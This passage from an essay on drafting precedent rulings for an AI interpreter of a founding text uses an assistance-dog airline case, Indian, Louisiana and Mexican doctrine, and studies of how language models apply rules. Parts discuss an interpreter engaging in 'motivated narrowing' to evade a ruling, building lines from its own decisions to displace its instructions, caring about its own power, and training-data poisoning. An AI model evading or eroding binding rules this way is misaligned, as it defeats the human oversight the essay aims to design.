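This is why the dog in the first variant has a job that it does off the leash. Without that detail, a passenger who could easily clip on a leash might claim a right to refuse one. But if the dog can work just as well on a leash, an airline that asks her to use one is not stopping her from travelling.

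The extra detail lets the interpreter distinguish the next case by saying that the passenger's dog *could* do its job on a leash. But a trainer could check that claim about the dog, and it affects only whether the passenger must use a leash. If she agrees to use one, the claim gives the airline no reason to leave the dog behind.

### Cases missing from the list

If the founders decide six variants, the interpreter may draw conclusions from the ones they didn't decide. Because the list includes a sore paw but no ear infection, the interpreter might infer that the founders considered ailments, protected dogs with sore paws, and deliberately left out other ailments. Lawyers often read lists in statutes this way.

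The Indian Supreme Court said in *Shambu Nath Mehra* that illustrations don't exhaust their section. Founders can write the same principle into the text. "These variants are not exhaustive" is a good start, but on its own it leaves the interpreter free to decide the ear infection case either way. A better clause would be: "These variants are examples. A case's absence from them is no reason to decide it either way. Decide it by the ruling's stated reason." Under this clause, the passenger wins because the ear infection doesn't endanger anyone and she still needs her dog.

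Even with this clause, the interpreter could be influenced by the list without admitting it. People checking for drift can look for this by comparing how it treats listed ailments and similar unlisted ones.

If the founders add more variants to fill the gaps, that helps with each new case, but it also makes the list look complete, so the next omission seems more deliberate. Someone might well think that six thousand variants were meant to cover everything, while nobody would think so of six.

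Prussia's General State Laws of 1794 are the classic warning against trying to settle everything. The code had about 19,000 provisions on subjects from property to family life. One required a healthy mother to breastfeed her child, and the next let the father decide for how long. Judges who found the law unclear had to ask a state commission what it meant. Prussia stopped requiring this in 1798, so the code's detail had not removed the need for judges to interpret it.

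The Prussian drafters mostly wrote detailed rules rather than examples, and their code had to cover far more than one founding text does. But people who draft examples face the same temptation, and Macaulay's more modest project also grew quickly. In July 1838, The Spectator reported that his draft had 488 clauses and that the illustrations were nearly as long as the laws.

Founders need a way to decide when to stop adding variants. They could add one only if it tests a part of the reason that no other variant tests, or if it rules out an excuse that a reasonable person might accept. A dog with a sore ear meets neither condition once the list has a dog with a sore paw. A healthy dog that terrifies the passenger in the next seat probably qualifies, because it's not obvious whether frightening someone counts as endangering them. The founders would have to decide that, and they may disagree.

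### Old examples

The 2023 code has kept some very old illustrations, which the senior advocate Sanjoy Ghose makes fun of in Bar and Bench's *Paramours, palanquins, cannons and horses on the road to nyaya*. He finds palanquins, cannons, an indigo plant, the bullock with its treasure, and surgeons drilling into skulls with a technique that neurosurgeons gave up long ago.

Most of these examples still work. A thief who drives away a van full of televisions has moved the televisions, just as the man with the bullock moved the treasure. A reader can see this because the illustration is about moving property, and the bullock is incidental. An assistance dog may seem just as dated in two hundred years, but if the founders have explained that the passenger can't travel without it, a reader can apply the variant to whatever has replaced dogs.

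Examples age worse when people's values change. Ghose's strongest complaint is about an illustration in which a soldier fires on a mob, as his superior ordered and the law required, and commits no offence. The example made sense to a colonial government, but Ghose thinks it unpardonable that a code meant to "decolonise" the law repeats it. He suggests using a dam operator who opens the gates on orders during a flood, which would illustrate the same rule. Reinterpreting the old example would not satisfy him, because he objects to presenting a soldier firing on a mob as normal.

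Founders can't avoid this problem, since they fix variants so that later readers can't change the answers. They can limit it by choosing examples that don't depend on one period's view of who deserves protection, and by letting whoever may amend the founding text replace a variant openly. The power to replace examples may not be enough, since India's legislature was free to write new ones in 2023 and mostly copied the old ones.

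### Cases that nobody has argued

In a real court case, each side looks for weaknesses in the other's arguments, but nobody argues for the airline in an invented case. The founders also choose the facts, so they can make a hard question look easy without noticing.

The Code had this problem. *The codification enterprise* points out that the British law commissions for India employed no Indians. In one illustration in the draft, a widow consents to sati, the burning of a widow with her husband's body, and A lights the fire. A is guilty of culpable homicide by consent. Most people today would agree that A committed a serious crime, but the commissioners were deciding how criminal law should treat an Indian custom with no Indian member to tell them how freely a widow could consent with her family standing around the fire.

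A mistaken example can do more harm than a mistaken sentence in a long rule, because people remember examples. In 1877 the Chief Justice of the Allahabad High Court, Robert Stuart, complained that illustrations sometimes misled readers and that the lower courts paid more attention to them than to the Act. SCC Online rightly criticises the colonial arrogance of his remarks about Indian judges, but he had a point that illustrations need to be extremely clear and almost infallibly correct.

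The founders can supply much of the missing argument. They could appoint one lawyer to argue for the passenger and another for the airline in every variant, and hear from disabled travellers, cabin crew and vets before they decide. They could also borrow facts from real disputes, where people have already tried hard to win. Judges and legal advisers reviewed Macaulay's draft over a long period, and a new commission began to examine it in 1845. But they were lawyers checking a text, and a passenger who has been left at the gate with her dog may notice different problems.

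## Lines of repeated decisions: Louisiana and Mexico

One weakness of invented examples is that nobody argued them. Founders can partly avoid this by adopting several complete rulings on one principle, each from a dispute in which both sides were heard. To narrow the principle, an interpreter must then explain away more than one case. Civil-law systems, which rest on codes passed by legislatures, have a doctrine called *jurisprudence constante*, which gives weight to a line of cases because courts have decided the same point in the same way many times. Under the common-law doctrine of *stare decisis*, a single decision of a higher court binds the courts below it.

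### The case for waiting

Goodhart's *Case Law in England and America* (1930) quotes Lambert, a French professor, as saying that under French civil-law practice a judgment bound neither the lower courts nor the court that gave it. Appeal courts could oppose the Court of Cassation, the country's highest ordinary court, and their opposition sometimes led it to change its position. The courts' practice became a source of law only after they had repeatedly decided a point the same way.

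Judge Henry of the Mixed Tribunals of Egypt, who applied civil law, compared the two doctrines in a 1929 article. Goodhart quotes his estimate that the broad principles in the codes settled "certainly 99 per cent" of the cases before the courts. If Henry was right, his estimate is a good argument for *jurisprudence constante*. When the code already answers nearly every question, courts lose little by waiting for several decisions before they treat a point as fixed. The argument is weaker for a founding text, because a word like "discrimination" settles far fewer disputes than a long code does. Founders who wait for a line of decisions to form therefore leave many more questions open in the meantime.

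The English reply was that certainty is worth an occasional injustice. In 1898 Lord Halsbury warned that litigation would never end if people could reopen any question by saying that theirs was "not an ordinary case", "whatever that may mean". Goodhart found six cases in one volume of the 1926 law reports in which a judge said he might have decided differently without a binding precedent. So a single precedent can bind judges who dislike it. But Goodhart was looking for judges who had followed precedent reluctantly, so his search would have missed any who had found a way around one. The Australian professor Jethro Brown thought that judges were showing more ingenuity in distinguishing inconvenient precedents. Goodhart objected that Brown gave no examples, and that whether a distinction is ingenious is a personal judgement.

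### One decision in Louisiana

Louisiana's civil code, kept from its French and Spanish past, recognises only legislation and custom as sources of law. The state's Supreme Court explained in 1970 that courts therefore need not follow a principle that a court has announced and applied only once, but that they should give great weight to a rule that a long line of cases has accepted and applied. *La jurisprudencia en la reforma judicial mexicana de 2021* (Soberanes Díez, 2023) reproduces the passage.

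In *Phyllis Kay Roby Doerr, et al. v. Mobil Oil Corporation, et al.* (2000, FindLaw), the court applied this view to one of its own earlier decisions. People in St. Bernard Parish said that a refinery had discharged hydrocarbons into the Mississippi and that the parish had then piped the contaminated water to at least 6,000 of them. The parish's insurer refused to cover the claims because the policy excluded injuries caused by the release of pollutants. The insurer relied on *Ducote*, a 1999 case in which a man cutting grass had overturned his tractor and ruptured an ammonia pipeline. The court had held in that case, by four votes to three, that the same exclusion applied whoever or whatever caused the release.

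The parish first tried to distinguish *Ducote* by arguing that an insured company's own employee had caused the leak in that case, while a third party had caused this one. This is an added condition, like the leash, and the court rejected it. Under *Ducote*'s reasoning, the policy excludes any injury that would not have happened without the release, so it doesn't matter who caused the release.

The court refused to narrow *Ducote* and overruled it instead. Read literally, the exclusion would also apply to someone who slips on a spilled bottle of drain cleaner, which nobody would call pollution. The insurer's side argued that dropping a precedent so soon would cause confusion. The court, which had only one decision to discard, answered that this argument confused *stare decisis* with *jurisprudence constante*.

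The Louisiana court tested the proposed distinction against the reason behind the precedent and then openly changed the law, which is nearly the opposite of what the US Supreme Court did to *Bivens*. An AI interpreter could copy only the first step, since it is not allowed to overrule precedent.

The doctrine also gives single decisions more force in practice than in theory. Before the Supreme Court took the case, the court of appeal had in effect applied *stare decisis* in ruling for the insurer. When told that *Ducote* was wrong, the court replied that "of course" it was bound by the Supreme Court's decisions, according to Counsel Stack's *Doerr v. Mobil Oil Corp* (2000).

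The court treats rules it has repeated differently. In *Doerr* it cited four of its decisions, from 1972 to 1993, for the rule that courts read ambiguous insurance policies in favour of the insured, and it used that rule against *Ducote* without asking whether the rule was sound. *State v. Breaux* involved a much longer line of decisions. According to Justia's *Louisiana Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, the court relied on the state constitution and nearly a century of decisions to hold that prosecutors may not join a capital charge with other felony charges. Because the constitution's text supported the same result, *Breaux* doesn't show how much weight the court would have given the decisions alone.

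### Mexico counts to five

Louisiana has never said how many decisions make a line, but Mexico settled on five. In an *amparo* suit, people ask a federal court to protect their constitutional rights. An 1882 law made it a crime for a judge to decide such a suit against an interpretation that the Supreme Court had fixed in at least five uniform decisions. A judge who did so deliberately faced dismissal and six months to three years in prison.

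Historians disagree about the reason for the rule, according to Hernández Chong Cuy (2025) in *Jurisprudencia y sistema de precedentes*. Some cite political tension between the courts and the executive, while others cite poor communications. The second explanation fits the penalty, since it would be harsh to imprison a judge over one decision that had never reached his town. An AI interpreter can read every ruling as soon as it appears, so it doesn't need repetition as notice.

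Under Mexico's rule before 2021, the five decisions had to agree, with no contrary decision interrupting them. Each needed at least eight of eleven votes in the full Supreme Court, four of five in one of its chambers, or all three in a collegiate circuit court, a federal court below it. The judges had to agree on the reasons as well as the result. If all five members of a chamber struck down a law, three because it broke a treaty and two because it broke the constitution, the decision did not count toward the five.

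A 2013 statute also required the five decisions to come from different sessions. Five identical cases decided on one day no longer counted, because nobody had taken time between decisions to reconsider the point.

Mexican courts published the result as a thesis, much like Brazil's. The full text of one from 1918 is that the states may impose mining taxes because the federal constitution does not expressly forbid it. Later theses were longer but still general, and until 2021 they normally left out the facts. Soberanes Díez gives an example of the harm this can do. A court decides that it must notify a party personally when it brings a hearing forward. The thesis then requires personal notice whenever the date changes, including for postponements, which the court never considered. Lawyers could look up the original judgments, but he says they rarely did. So most people who used a thesis never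 saw any variation in the facts of the five cases behind it.

### Why one decision now binds

A constitutional reform in March 2021 ended the rule of five for Mexico's Supreme Court. The reasons in a single decision now bind every other Mexican court if enough justices support them. The law firm ECIJA notes in its summary of the new rules that facts and points of law are not binding if they were not needed to justify the decision. A drafter could use that provision to keep the leash out of the binding part of the airline ruling, but an interpreter could also use it to argue that part of the stated reason was unnecessary.

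The reform's sponsors argued that the old method slowed the development of case law, and that lower courts could lawfully ignore a landmark decision because it was the only one of its kind. They also wanted to strengthen the Supreme Court's authority, spare people from litigating questions it had already answered, and stop courts and lawyers from habitually quoting theses without their context. Theses now include a section on the facts.

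Hernández Chong Cuy, a federal circuit judge, finds none of this convincing. She says lower courts already copied the Supreme Court almost automatically, and the five-decision requirement had nothing to do with careless quoting. People had to litigate settled questions, she argues, because case law does not bind government agencies, and the reform did not change that. She also thinks repetition gave judges time to reflect, let weak ideas fail before they became binding, and let other judges learn about a rule while it was still forming. In her view, the reform was really a means of political control, because whoever persuaded eight justices in one case could determine the outcome of every similar case in Mexico.

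Her first point weakens her last one a little, because if lower courts were already copying the Supreme Court, the reform gave it less new power than she fears. But judges who copy only out of habit can still refuse in a case that troubles them, and a legal duty takes away that option.

A second reform, in 2024, lowered the threshold. Since September 2025, when justices elected by voters took office, the Supreme Court has had nine members and no chambers, and six votes make the reasons in one decision binding. The Court may still depart from its own precedents. When Hernández Chong Cuy wrote, the rule of five applied only in the collegiate circuit courts. Their decisions must still be unanimous, but the 2021 reform dropped the requirement that they come from different sessions.

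The number of cases matters too. Over the past decade the Mexican Supreme Court has disposed of an average of about 5,300 cases a year, while the US Supreme Court decides a hundred or so at most. Judges can't keep up with thousands of decisions when any of them might bind. The rule of five at least picked out the points that kept coming up.

### Three rulings on different facts

The Mexican debate is mostly about when a decision should bind. A reference ruling binds from the start, so founders instead need repetition to show what a ruling did *not* depend on. Suppose they adopt these three rulings, all in the passenger's favor.

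| Ruling | Carrier | What the dog does | Leash | Advance notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | airline | guides a blind passenger | yes | yes |
| 2 | railway | fetches things for a wheelchair user | no | yes |
| 3 | ferry | warns a passenger of epileptic seizures | yes | no |

Each ruling gives the same reason, that the passenger cannot travel without the dog and the dog endangers nobody on board. The wheelchair user won without a leash and the ferry passenger won without giving notice, so neither is necessary. To require either one across the whole line, an interpreter would have to say that one of the three rulings was wrong, which it is not allowed to do.

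The interpreter could still add a separate condition to each ruling, unless the founding text makes Mullins's constraint on related cases binding and so requires it to read all three rulings together.

A single ruling stripped of every incidental advantage would exclude the leash and the notice just as well as a line of rulings, but a line also shows how general the reason is. After rulings on an airline, a railway and a ferry, it is hard to deny that the principle covers passenger transport, and equally hard to extend it to a laboratory. This partly answers Caputo's worry that a model can't learn from decided cases alone which similarities matter.

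A line of decisions won't necessarily include varied facts, though. Suppose nine out of ten assistance dogs in real disputes are on a leash. If a court takes five cases as they come, the chance that all five dogs are leashed is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. After twenty cases it is still about 12 per cent. So Mexico's five decisions would often have left an interpreter free to treat the leash as a condition of the rule. Founders who choose their cases can prevent this by including just one with an unleashed dog.

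### Gaps that repetition leaves

All three rulings are about dogs, so an interpreter could limit the principle to dogs and let a carrier refuse an assistance monkey without contradicting any of the outcomes. Drafters will tend to overlook facts like this because they are the same in every case and look like background. Drafters can avoid this by listing what the rulings have in common before adopting them and asking, for each item, whether the passenger would have lost without it.

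Some shared facts appear only when someone describes the cases more abstractly. The first passenger used a leash and gave notice, the second gave notice, and the third used a leash. An interpreter might say that each had taken at least one precaution. Reading the three rulings together doesn't exclude this as a condition, and under that condition a passenger who gave no notice and whose dog works off the leash would lose. One ruling in the line should therefore involve a passenger who took neither precaution.

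Exceptions are a bigger problem. If a dog barks all night on a sleeper train, the railway can point to a fact that no ruling in the line addresses. Under the stated reason, the barking should not matter, because the dog endangers nobody and its owner still needs it. But the exception stays open whether the line has three rulings about quiet dogs or three hundred.

A contrary decision can also break a line. In Mexico, one such decision could stop the count before it reached five, and *jurisprudence constante* also depends on decisions agreeing. An interpreter that may not overrule any of the three rulings might decide one case in favour of a bus company and then declare that the case law is no longer constant. Founders should close the line to new decisions on the day they adopt it, so that no later decision can weaken it.

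### Adopting a whole line at once

Founders can adopt five rulings on one principle on the same day instead of waiting decades for disputes to arise. This avoids the long period in which nobody knows whether a line will form. But Mexico stopped counting this kind of repetition in 2013. Although the five rulings have varied facts, the same people wrote them at the same time, so they don't show that the principle held up when it was reconsidered.

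Founders could recover some of that by giving each case to a different panel, months apart, and not showing any panel the others' rulings. If the panels reach the same result for the same reason, the founders have some evidence that the principle is sound. If the panels disagree, the founders find out before making any ruling binding. They should also copy Mexico's separate vote on reasons, because five unanimous results with three different explanations would give the interpreter a choice of principles.

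A mistake repeated across a line of rulings is harder to undo than a mistake in a single ruling. Louisiana got rid of *Ducote* within two years, partly because it stood alone. Soberanes Díez describes how Mexico's voting rules could keep an old line in force. Suppose the Supreme Court established a binding rule in 2005, and in January 2022 six of its eleven justices rejected it. Six votes were too few to create a new binding rule, so a trial judge strictly had to keep applying the old one. If the founders of a charter adopt five rulings based on a mistaken principle, whoever has the power to amend the text has to replace all five, because any left in place would contradict the correction.

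### When the interpreter's own decisions count

The most dangerous version of this device lets the AI interpreter add its own decisions to the line. Suppose it wrongly decides that a carrier may refuse a dog with a sore paw. It cites that decision in the next case, and after a few more it can describe the exception as settled case law. People checking for drift will find that the latest decision agrees with the ones before it, even though the line began with a small error.

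Courts can make this mistake too, but slowly, and usually with several judges involved. An AI interpreter could decide five cases in a minute. Its agreement with itself is also weaker evidence, because five copies of one model may share the same flaw. Requiring unanimity would not help, and neither would Mexico's old rule about different sessions, unless something had changed the model's reasoning between sessions.

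Soberanes Díez points out that in Mexico, if a circuit court decides a question the same way in five unanimous decisions, its answer binds the judges below it. If seven of the Supreme Court's eleven justices then took the opposite view, their decision would not have bound anyone, and the lower judges had to follow the circuit court. A line of the interpreter's own decisions could similarly displace the founders' reference ruling by making it look like an isolated old case.

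The founding text should therefore say that the interpreter's decisions never count towards a line, however many there are and however consistent they are. The interpreter should still be able to consult its earlier decisions, because it would need to treat similar passengers alike and people need to know what to expect. But it should have to justify each new result from the reference rulings. If one of its decisions deserves more authority, the human panel that reviews its distinctions can hear arguments on both sides and propose the decision to whoever may amend the text.

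## How language models interpret rules and precedents

Suppose an AI interpreter lets a railway refuse the dog with the sore paw. It may have misread the ruling, for example by overlooking that illness matters only if it endangers people. It may be unstable, so that a differently worded question would have led it to side with the passenger. Or it may have read the ruling correctly but looked for a way around it, which is motivated narrowing.

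The written opinion could be identical in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Clearer drafting may prevent a misreading, and asking the same question in several ways can reveal instability. Neither helps much when the interpreter is biased toward a different result, because it can read a clear ruling correctly and still search it for gaps.

Researchers have started to measure how language models read rules, though mostly rules with no decided cases attached.

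### Five models and 56 rules

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues tested whether models agree on what a rule requires. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic published for its AI model Claude in 2023. One is "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." They gave five open models (two Qwens, two Gemmas and a Llama) real conversations between people and a chatbot, and asked whether the chatbot's reply complied with each rule. The models had to answer yes or no with a confidence score, without explanation.

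The researchers measured disagreement with Shannon entropy. If a share *p* of the judges says yes, the entropy is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the judges split evenly. With five judges, a 4–1 split gives about 0.72 and a 3–2 split about 0.97. The researchers scored each rule by averaging its entropy over all the conversations.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. This sounds worse than it is, because if each of five models independently gave an odd answer only 13% of the time, at least one would dissent in about half of the conversations.

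But the models disagreed much more about some rules. One required a response to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and protection against discrimination. The models split over it in 94% of conversations, with an average entropy of 0.81. The rule's wording is probably part of the problem, because it's unclear whether a reply about a pasta recipe breaks the rule by not mentioning equality. Still, founders who write "discrimination" into a charter should not assume that different models will apply the word the same way.

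The researchers also had one of the five models, Qwen2.5, judge conversations under twelve different instructions about how to interpret rules. Of all 56 rules, Qwen2.5's answers varied least on the discrimination rule (entropy of about 0.03), which was the rule that had divided the five models most. Founders who checked this rule by briefing many copies of Qwen2.5 in different ways would have concluded that it was the clearest in the set. This is fairly direct evidence for the earlier worry that copies of a single interpreter make poor checks on each other.

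### Broad readers

He and colleagues tested how the models read rules by default. They had the models judge the conversations first without guidance, then when told to read the rule narrowly, by the ordinary meaning of its words, and then when told to read it broadly, by its purpose. Where the narrow and broad readings gave opposite answers, the researchers checked which one matched the unguided answer.

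All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average. That reading dominated for rules about existential risk and about life, liberty and personal security, but most models read more narrowly when the rule was to avoid toxicity, racism and sexism, or not to offend any non-western cultural tradition.

In this experiment, a "broad" reading follows a rule's purpose, even where that departs from the text. An interpreter that reads this way might extend the airline ruling to a ferry and an assistance monkey, but it might also add an exception wherever it thinks the purpose is missing. A broad default may therefore not protect founders who are worried about narrowing. If the interpreter's idea of the purpose has drifted, a broad reading can leave a ruling with as little effect as a narrow one would.

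### Prescribing a way to read

One remedy is to tell every interpreter to use the same method. He and colleagues adapted twelve strategies from *Reading Law*, a book on legal interpretation by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. They tested each strategy on the five rules that had divided the models most, using 5,000 conversations. The table shows the average entropy with no strategy, then with the strategies that left the least and the most disagreement.

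| Rule, shortened | No strategy | Least disagreement | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise equality and protection against discrimination | 0.81 | 0.55, treat lists as complete | 0.79, read narrowly |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57, give every word an effect | 0.71, apply general terms generally |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43, treat lists as complete | 0.67, leave omitted cases uncovered |
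| Avoid unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40, read broadly | 0.55, treat lists as complete |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42, make the parts compatible | 0.57, give repeated words one meaning |

Most strategies reduced disagreement, but no strategy was best for every rule. Even the lowest score, 0.40, corresponds to one model dissenting in 55% of the conversations. The third column also slightly overstates the method's benefit because it reports the best of twelve results, while founders would have to choose a strategy before seeing how it performed.

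The strategy that worked best for the discrimination rule would be a bad choice for reference rulings. Under it, the interpreter assumes that anything missing from a list was left out on purpose. Applied to the six variants of the airline ruling, this assumption would suggest that the founders meant to leave a dog with an ear infection unprotected. Any increase in agreement among models would then be agreement on a wrong result.

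### Rewriting the rule

The other remedy in the study is to redraft the rule. A single model, Qwen2.5, acted as twelve interpreters by using each strategy in turn. A smaller model proposed new wordings for the five rules on which those interpreters disagreed most. In one version, the researchers prompted the smaller model for ten candidates per round and kept the one with the least disagreement. In another, they trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement among the interpreters and closeness to the original text. They then tested the new wordings on 5,000 conversations not used for drafting.

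| Original rule, shortened | Revised rule, shortened | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
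| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large improvements. An average of 0.027 would result if one of the twelve interpreters dissented in about one conversation in fifteen. Seven people also compared the wordings, and for each revision in the table, most saw no substantial change in meaning.

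But the first three revisions turn a duty to do something into a duty not to do something. The pasta recipe doesn't oppose torture, so interpreters might disagree about whether it breaks the original rule. It plainly doesn't condone torture, so they can agree that it satisfies the revision. Some of the new agreement probably comes from weakening the rule. The same thing could happen to a reference ruling. If founders kept whichever draft produced the most agreement, they might well end up with "The airline must carry a *leashed* assistance dog", because people disagreed about unleashed dogs.

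The version without training went wrong more visibly. It turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement that every response include an original song or rhyme promoting positive behaviour. Interpreters can easily agree on whether a response contains a rhyme. For four of the five rules, most human reviewers did not think this method had kept the meaning.

He and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that a revised rule matches what the rulemaker intended. Founders can guard against a mismatch by deciding a set of cases first, then rejecting any draft that changes those answers, even if it increases agreement among interpreters. They should also test drafts on several different models, since all twelve interpreters in this study were Qwen2.5.

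### Models as judges

Unlike He and colleagues, who tested rules without precedents, Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a precedent to follow. It repeated an earlier experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The experiment had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

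The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had responded in the same way, while professional judges had responded to sympathy and not to the precedent. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model into deciding more like the judges, without success. Only 31 judges were spread over the four versions, so the contrast is more reliable as a description of GPT-4o than of federal judges.

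Their second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the judges had to decide which state's law applied when a passenger was hurt in a car accident after a friend offered a ride. Posner and Saran varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the governing law was a rule or a standard. A rule might choose the law of the state where the accident happened, while a standard might choose the law of the state most closely connected with the dispute.

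In this experiment, GPT-5 decided every case correctly under both the rule and the standard, so the rule's more precise wording did not improve its accuracy. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. The human judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant.

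Both results suggest that language models don't look for excuses to help a sympathetic party, but they are weaker evidence about reference rulings than they seem. A model can follow a precedent that plainly applies and still accept a bad distinction that someone else proposes. Choice-of-law problems with a known right answer are also easier than a dispute over whether a sore paw matters.

### Law without exceptions

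*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports the largest comparison, with six experiments and about 50,000 decisions in total. The experiments compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Participants read short stories in which a legal rule conflicted with a just outcome.

People tended to balance the law against justice, but the models mostly didn't. When told to follow the law, they largely ignored justice, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Asking them to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, though still far more rigid than people.

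An interpreter like this would probably protect the dog with the sore paw, but it might also put the infected dog on the plane if the founders had forgotten to write an exception. Drafters face a further risk because the interpreter responds sharply to instructions. A phrase such as "unless this would be unjust" might make it set the ruling aside whenever it thought the result unjust, rather than only in rare cases.

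Katz and Zamir also found that giving the models precedents had little effect on their decisions, which seems to conflict with *Judge AI*. Precedent may have had more room to affect decisions in the war crimes appeal. If a model already follows a clear rule almost every time, a precedent supporting that rule can't change its decisions much.

Requiring the models to give reasons had little effect either, although it did affect people. Brazil's code requires judges to justify distinctions partly on the idea that a judge who has to explain a decision will think harder about it. With an AI interpreter, founders can expect this duty to help mainly by giving human reviewers something to check.

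### The same question in other words

The models' answers in Katz and Zamir's experiments varied much less than people's did. But a model that answers a repeated question consistently can still answer differently when the question is reworded. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) tested how models apply the ordinary meaning of legal texts to facts. Changing the format of the question could produce very different conclusions, and the models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with human judgments. The law professor Jonathan Choi asked ChatGPT five legal questions, each phrased 2,000 ways, and its answers changed with the phrasing.

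How a model interprets a word also depends on its training data, which outsiders can tamper with. At a discussion reported by Harvard Law School, a speaker cited work by Google researchers suggesting that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data for as little as $60, for example by buying expired web domains. She concluded that language models do not read as an ordinary person would, because their design involves random and arbitrary choices. If later versions of an AI interpreter are trained on newer text, their understanding of "assistance dog" could change even if the ruling's wording does not.

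*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) concludes that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Coan and Surden (2025) argue that a model's legal analysis looks neutral, so the people using it can easily miss the choices built into it.

In these experiments, a researcher writes the question, but an AI interpreter deciding a real case would usually write its own. "Does the ruling cover this dog?" and "Was the airline entitled to refuse a dog that was unwell?" could lead to different answers, and the interpreter might ask the second without intending to evade the ruling. Founders could fix the form of the question in the founding text and require the interpreter to answer it in several equivalent wordings. If the answers differ, the case should go to the human panel.

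### Looking for a motive

Motivated narrowing is harder to test because a researcher has to show both that the model understood the rule and that something else determined its answer. The model's own explanation isn't enough. Posner warned in his lecture that the reasons a model gives may not be what determined its answer.

In *Entropy Jurisprudence*, Chen tested whether models follow a rule so explicit that anyone can check the result. Chen had models accept a formula that multiplies two quantities to produce a score, and then checked whether their judgments followed it. In 720 trials with six models and four borderline cases, some behaviour followed the instruction, some depended on context, and some was what Chen calls "prior-dominant". The last pattern comes closest to motivated narrowing, because the model accepts the rule but still judges by its earlier leanings. But those leanings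 can be habits from training, and the model need not be trying to reach any particular result. In another 2,400 trials, models had most trouble near the middle of the scale.

*TriBench-Ko* (2026) uses 1,414 true-or-false questions based on Korean court decisions to test several failures separately. Some questions check whether a model notices that a summary has left out a legally essential fact. Others repeat a question or reword it without changing its meaning. A third group adds a leading instruction, such as a hint that the lower court was right when the higher court had disagreed, to see whether the model changes its answer. Across 13 models, leaving out essential information was the dominant problem, and many models also struggled to identify the relevant precedents. Models still misread cases often enough that nobody should assume a bad distinction is deliberate.

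Researchers may eventually be able to look inside the model. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) studied 26 factors from trade-secret law, such as whether the defendant bribed the plaintiff's employee. They trained simple classifiers to detect each factor from the internal activity of three small open models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored at least 0.998 for every factor.

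If reviewers could read an AI interpreter's internal signals, they could check whether it had represented a dog as harmless before it wrote that the dog was dangerous. If it had, an innocent misreading would be a less likely explanation. But a classifier that only counted words and word pairs did almost as well as one that used the internal signals, so those signals may reflect vocabulary more than legal understanding. The test passages were also only two to four sentences long, and a model may represent a fact without using it in its decision.

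The table shows what each design can detect.

| Study | Misreading | Instability | Motivated narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | no, they had no correct answers to compare with | partly, across models, strategies and rule wordings | no |
| Posner and Saran | yes, where the law gives a clear answer | only across versions of the story | partly, if the motive is sympathy |
| Katz and Zamir | only where the rule is clear | yes, as variation between decisions | partly, if the motive is justice |
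| *Not ready for the bench* | partly, by comparison with people | yes | no |
| Chen | yes, against the formula | yes, across prompts | partly, as a prior that overrides the rule |
| *TriBench-Ko* | yes | yes | only pressure from the user |
| Zhang and Ashley | possibly, in future | no | possibly, in combination with other tests |

### Testing the drafting itself

The judging experiments vary whether a precedent is present or which side it supports. Drafters most need a comparison between two versions of the same precedent, one with its reasons, scope or examples and one without, but neither *Judge AI* nor Katz and Zamir report one. The evidence that drafting changes how models interpret a text therefore comes mainly from He and colleagues, whose rules had no precedents attached.

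A direct test would not be difficult to run. Researchers could give a model the airline ruling as a bare outcome, then with the stated reason, then with the list of material facts, and finally with the resolved variants. Under each version, the model would decide new cases, including harmless and dangerous ailments, whose answers a separate group of people had already settled. The researchers would count how often the model wrongly distinguished the ruling and how often it wrongly applied it, because a device that prevents every bad distinction is not much of an improvement if it also lets infected dogs onto planes. They should use several current models, because GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are all more than a year old.

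Such a test would still leave out the most worrying interpreter, one with a stake in the outcome. The models in these experiments answered questions about strangers' chats and invented lawsuits, and nothing happened to them if the passenger won. An AI interpreter with long-term authority might come to dislike a ruling, or care about how its decisions affect its own power. Researchers could imitate part of this by training a model to favour airlines, without telling it to disobey the ruling, and then repeating the test. If the variants reduced bad distinctions in an ordinary model but not in that one, founders would know that the drafting helps with misunderstanding but does little to stop an interpreter that wants a different result.

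## Testing a draft ruling against machine-generated distinctions

An experiment like that would show founders which drafting devices work in general, but not whether the ruling they are about to adopt has a gap. To find out, they can give the draft to language models and ask them to play an interpreter trying to avoid following it. The models invent cases and propose distinctions, and the drafters repair the gaps before the ruling is adopted.

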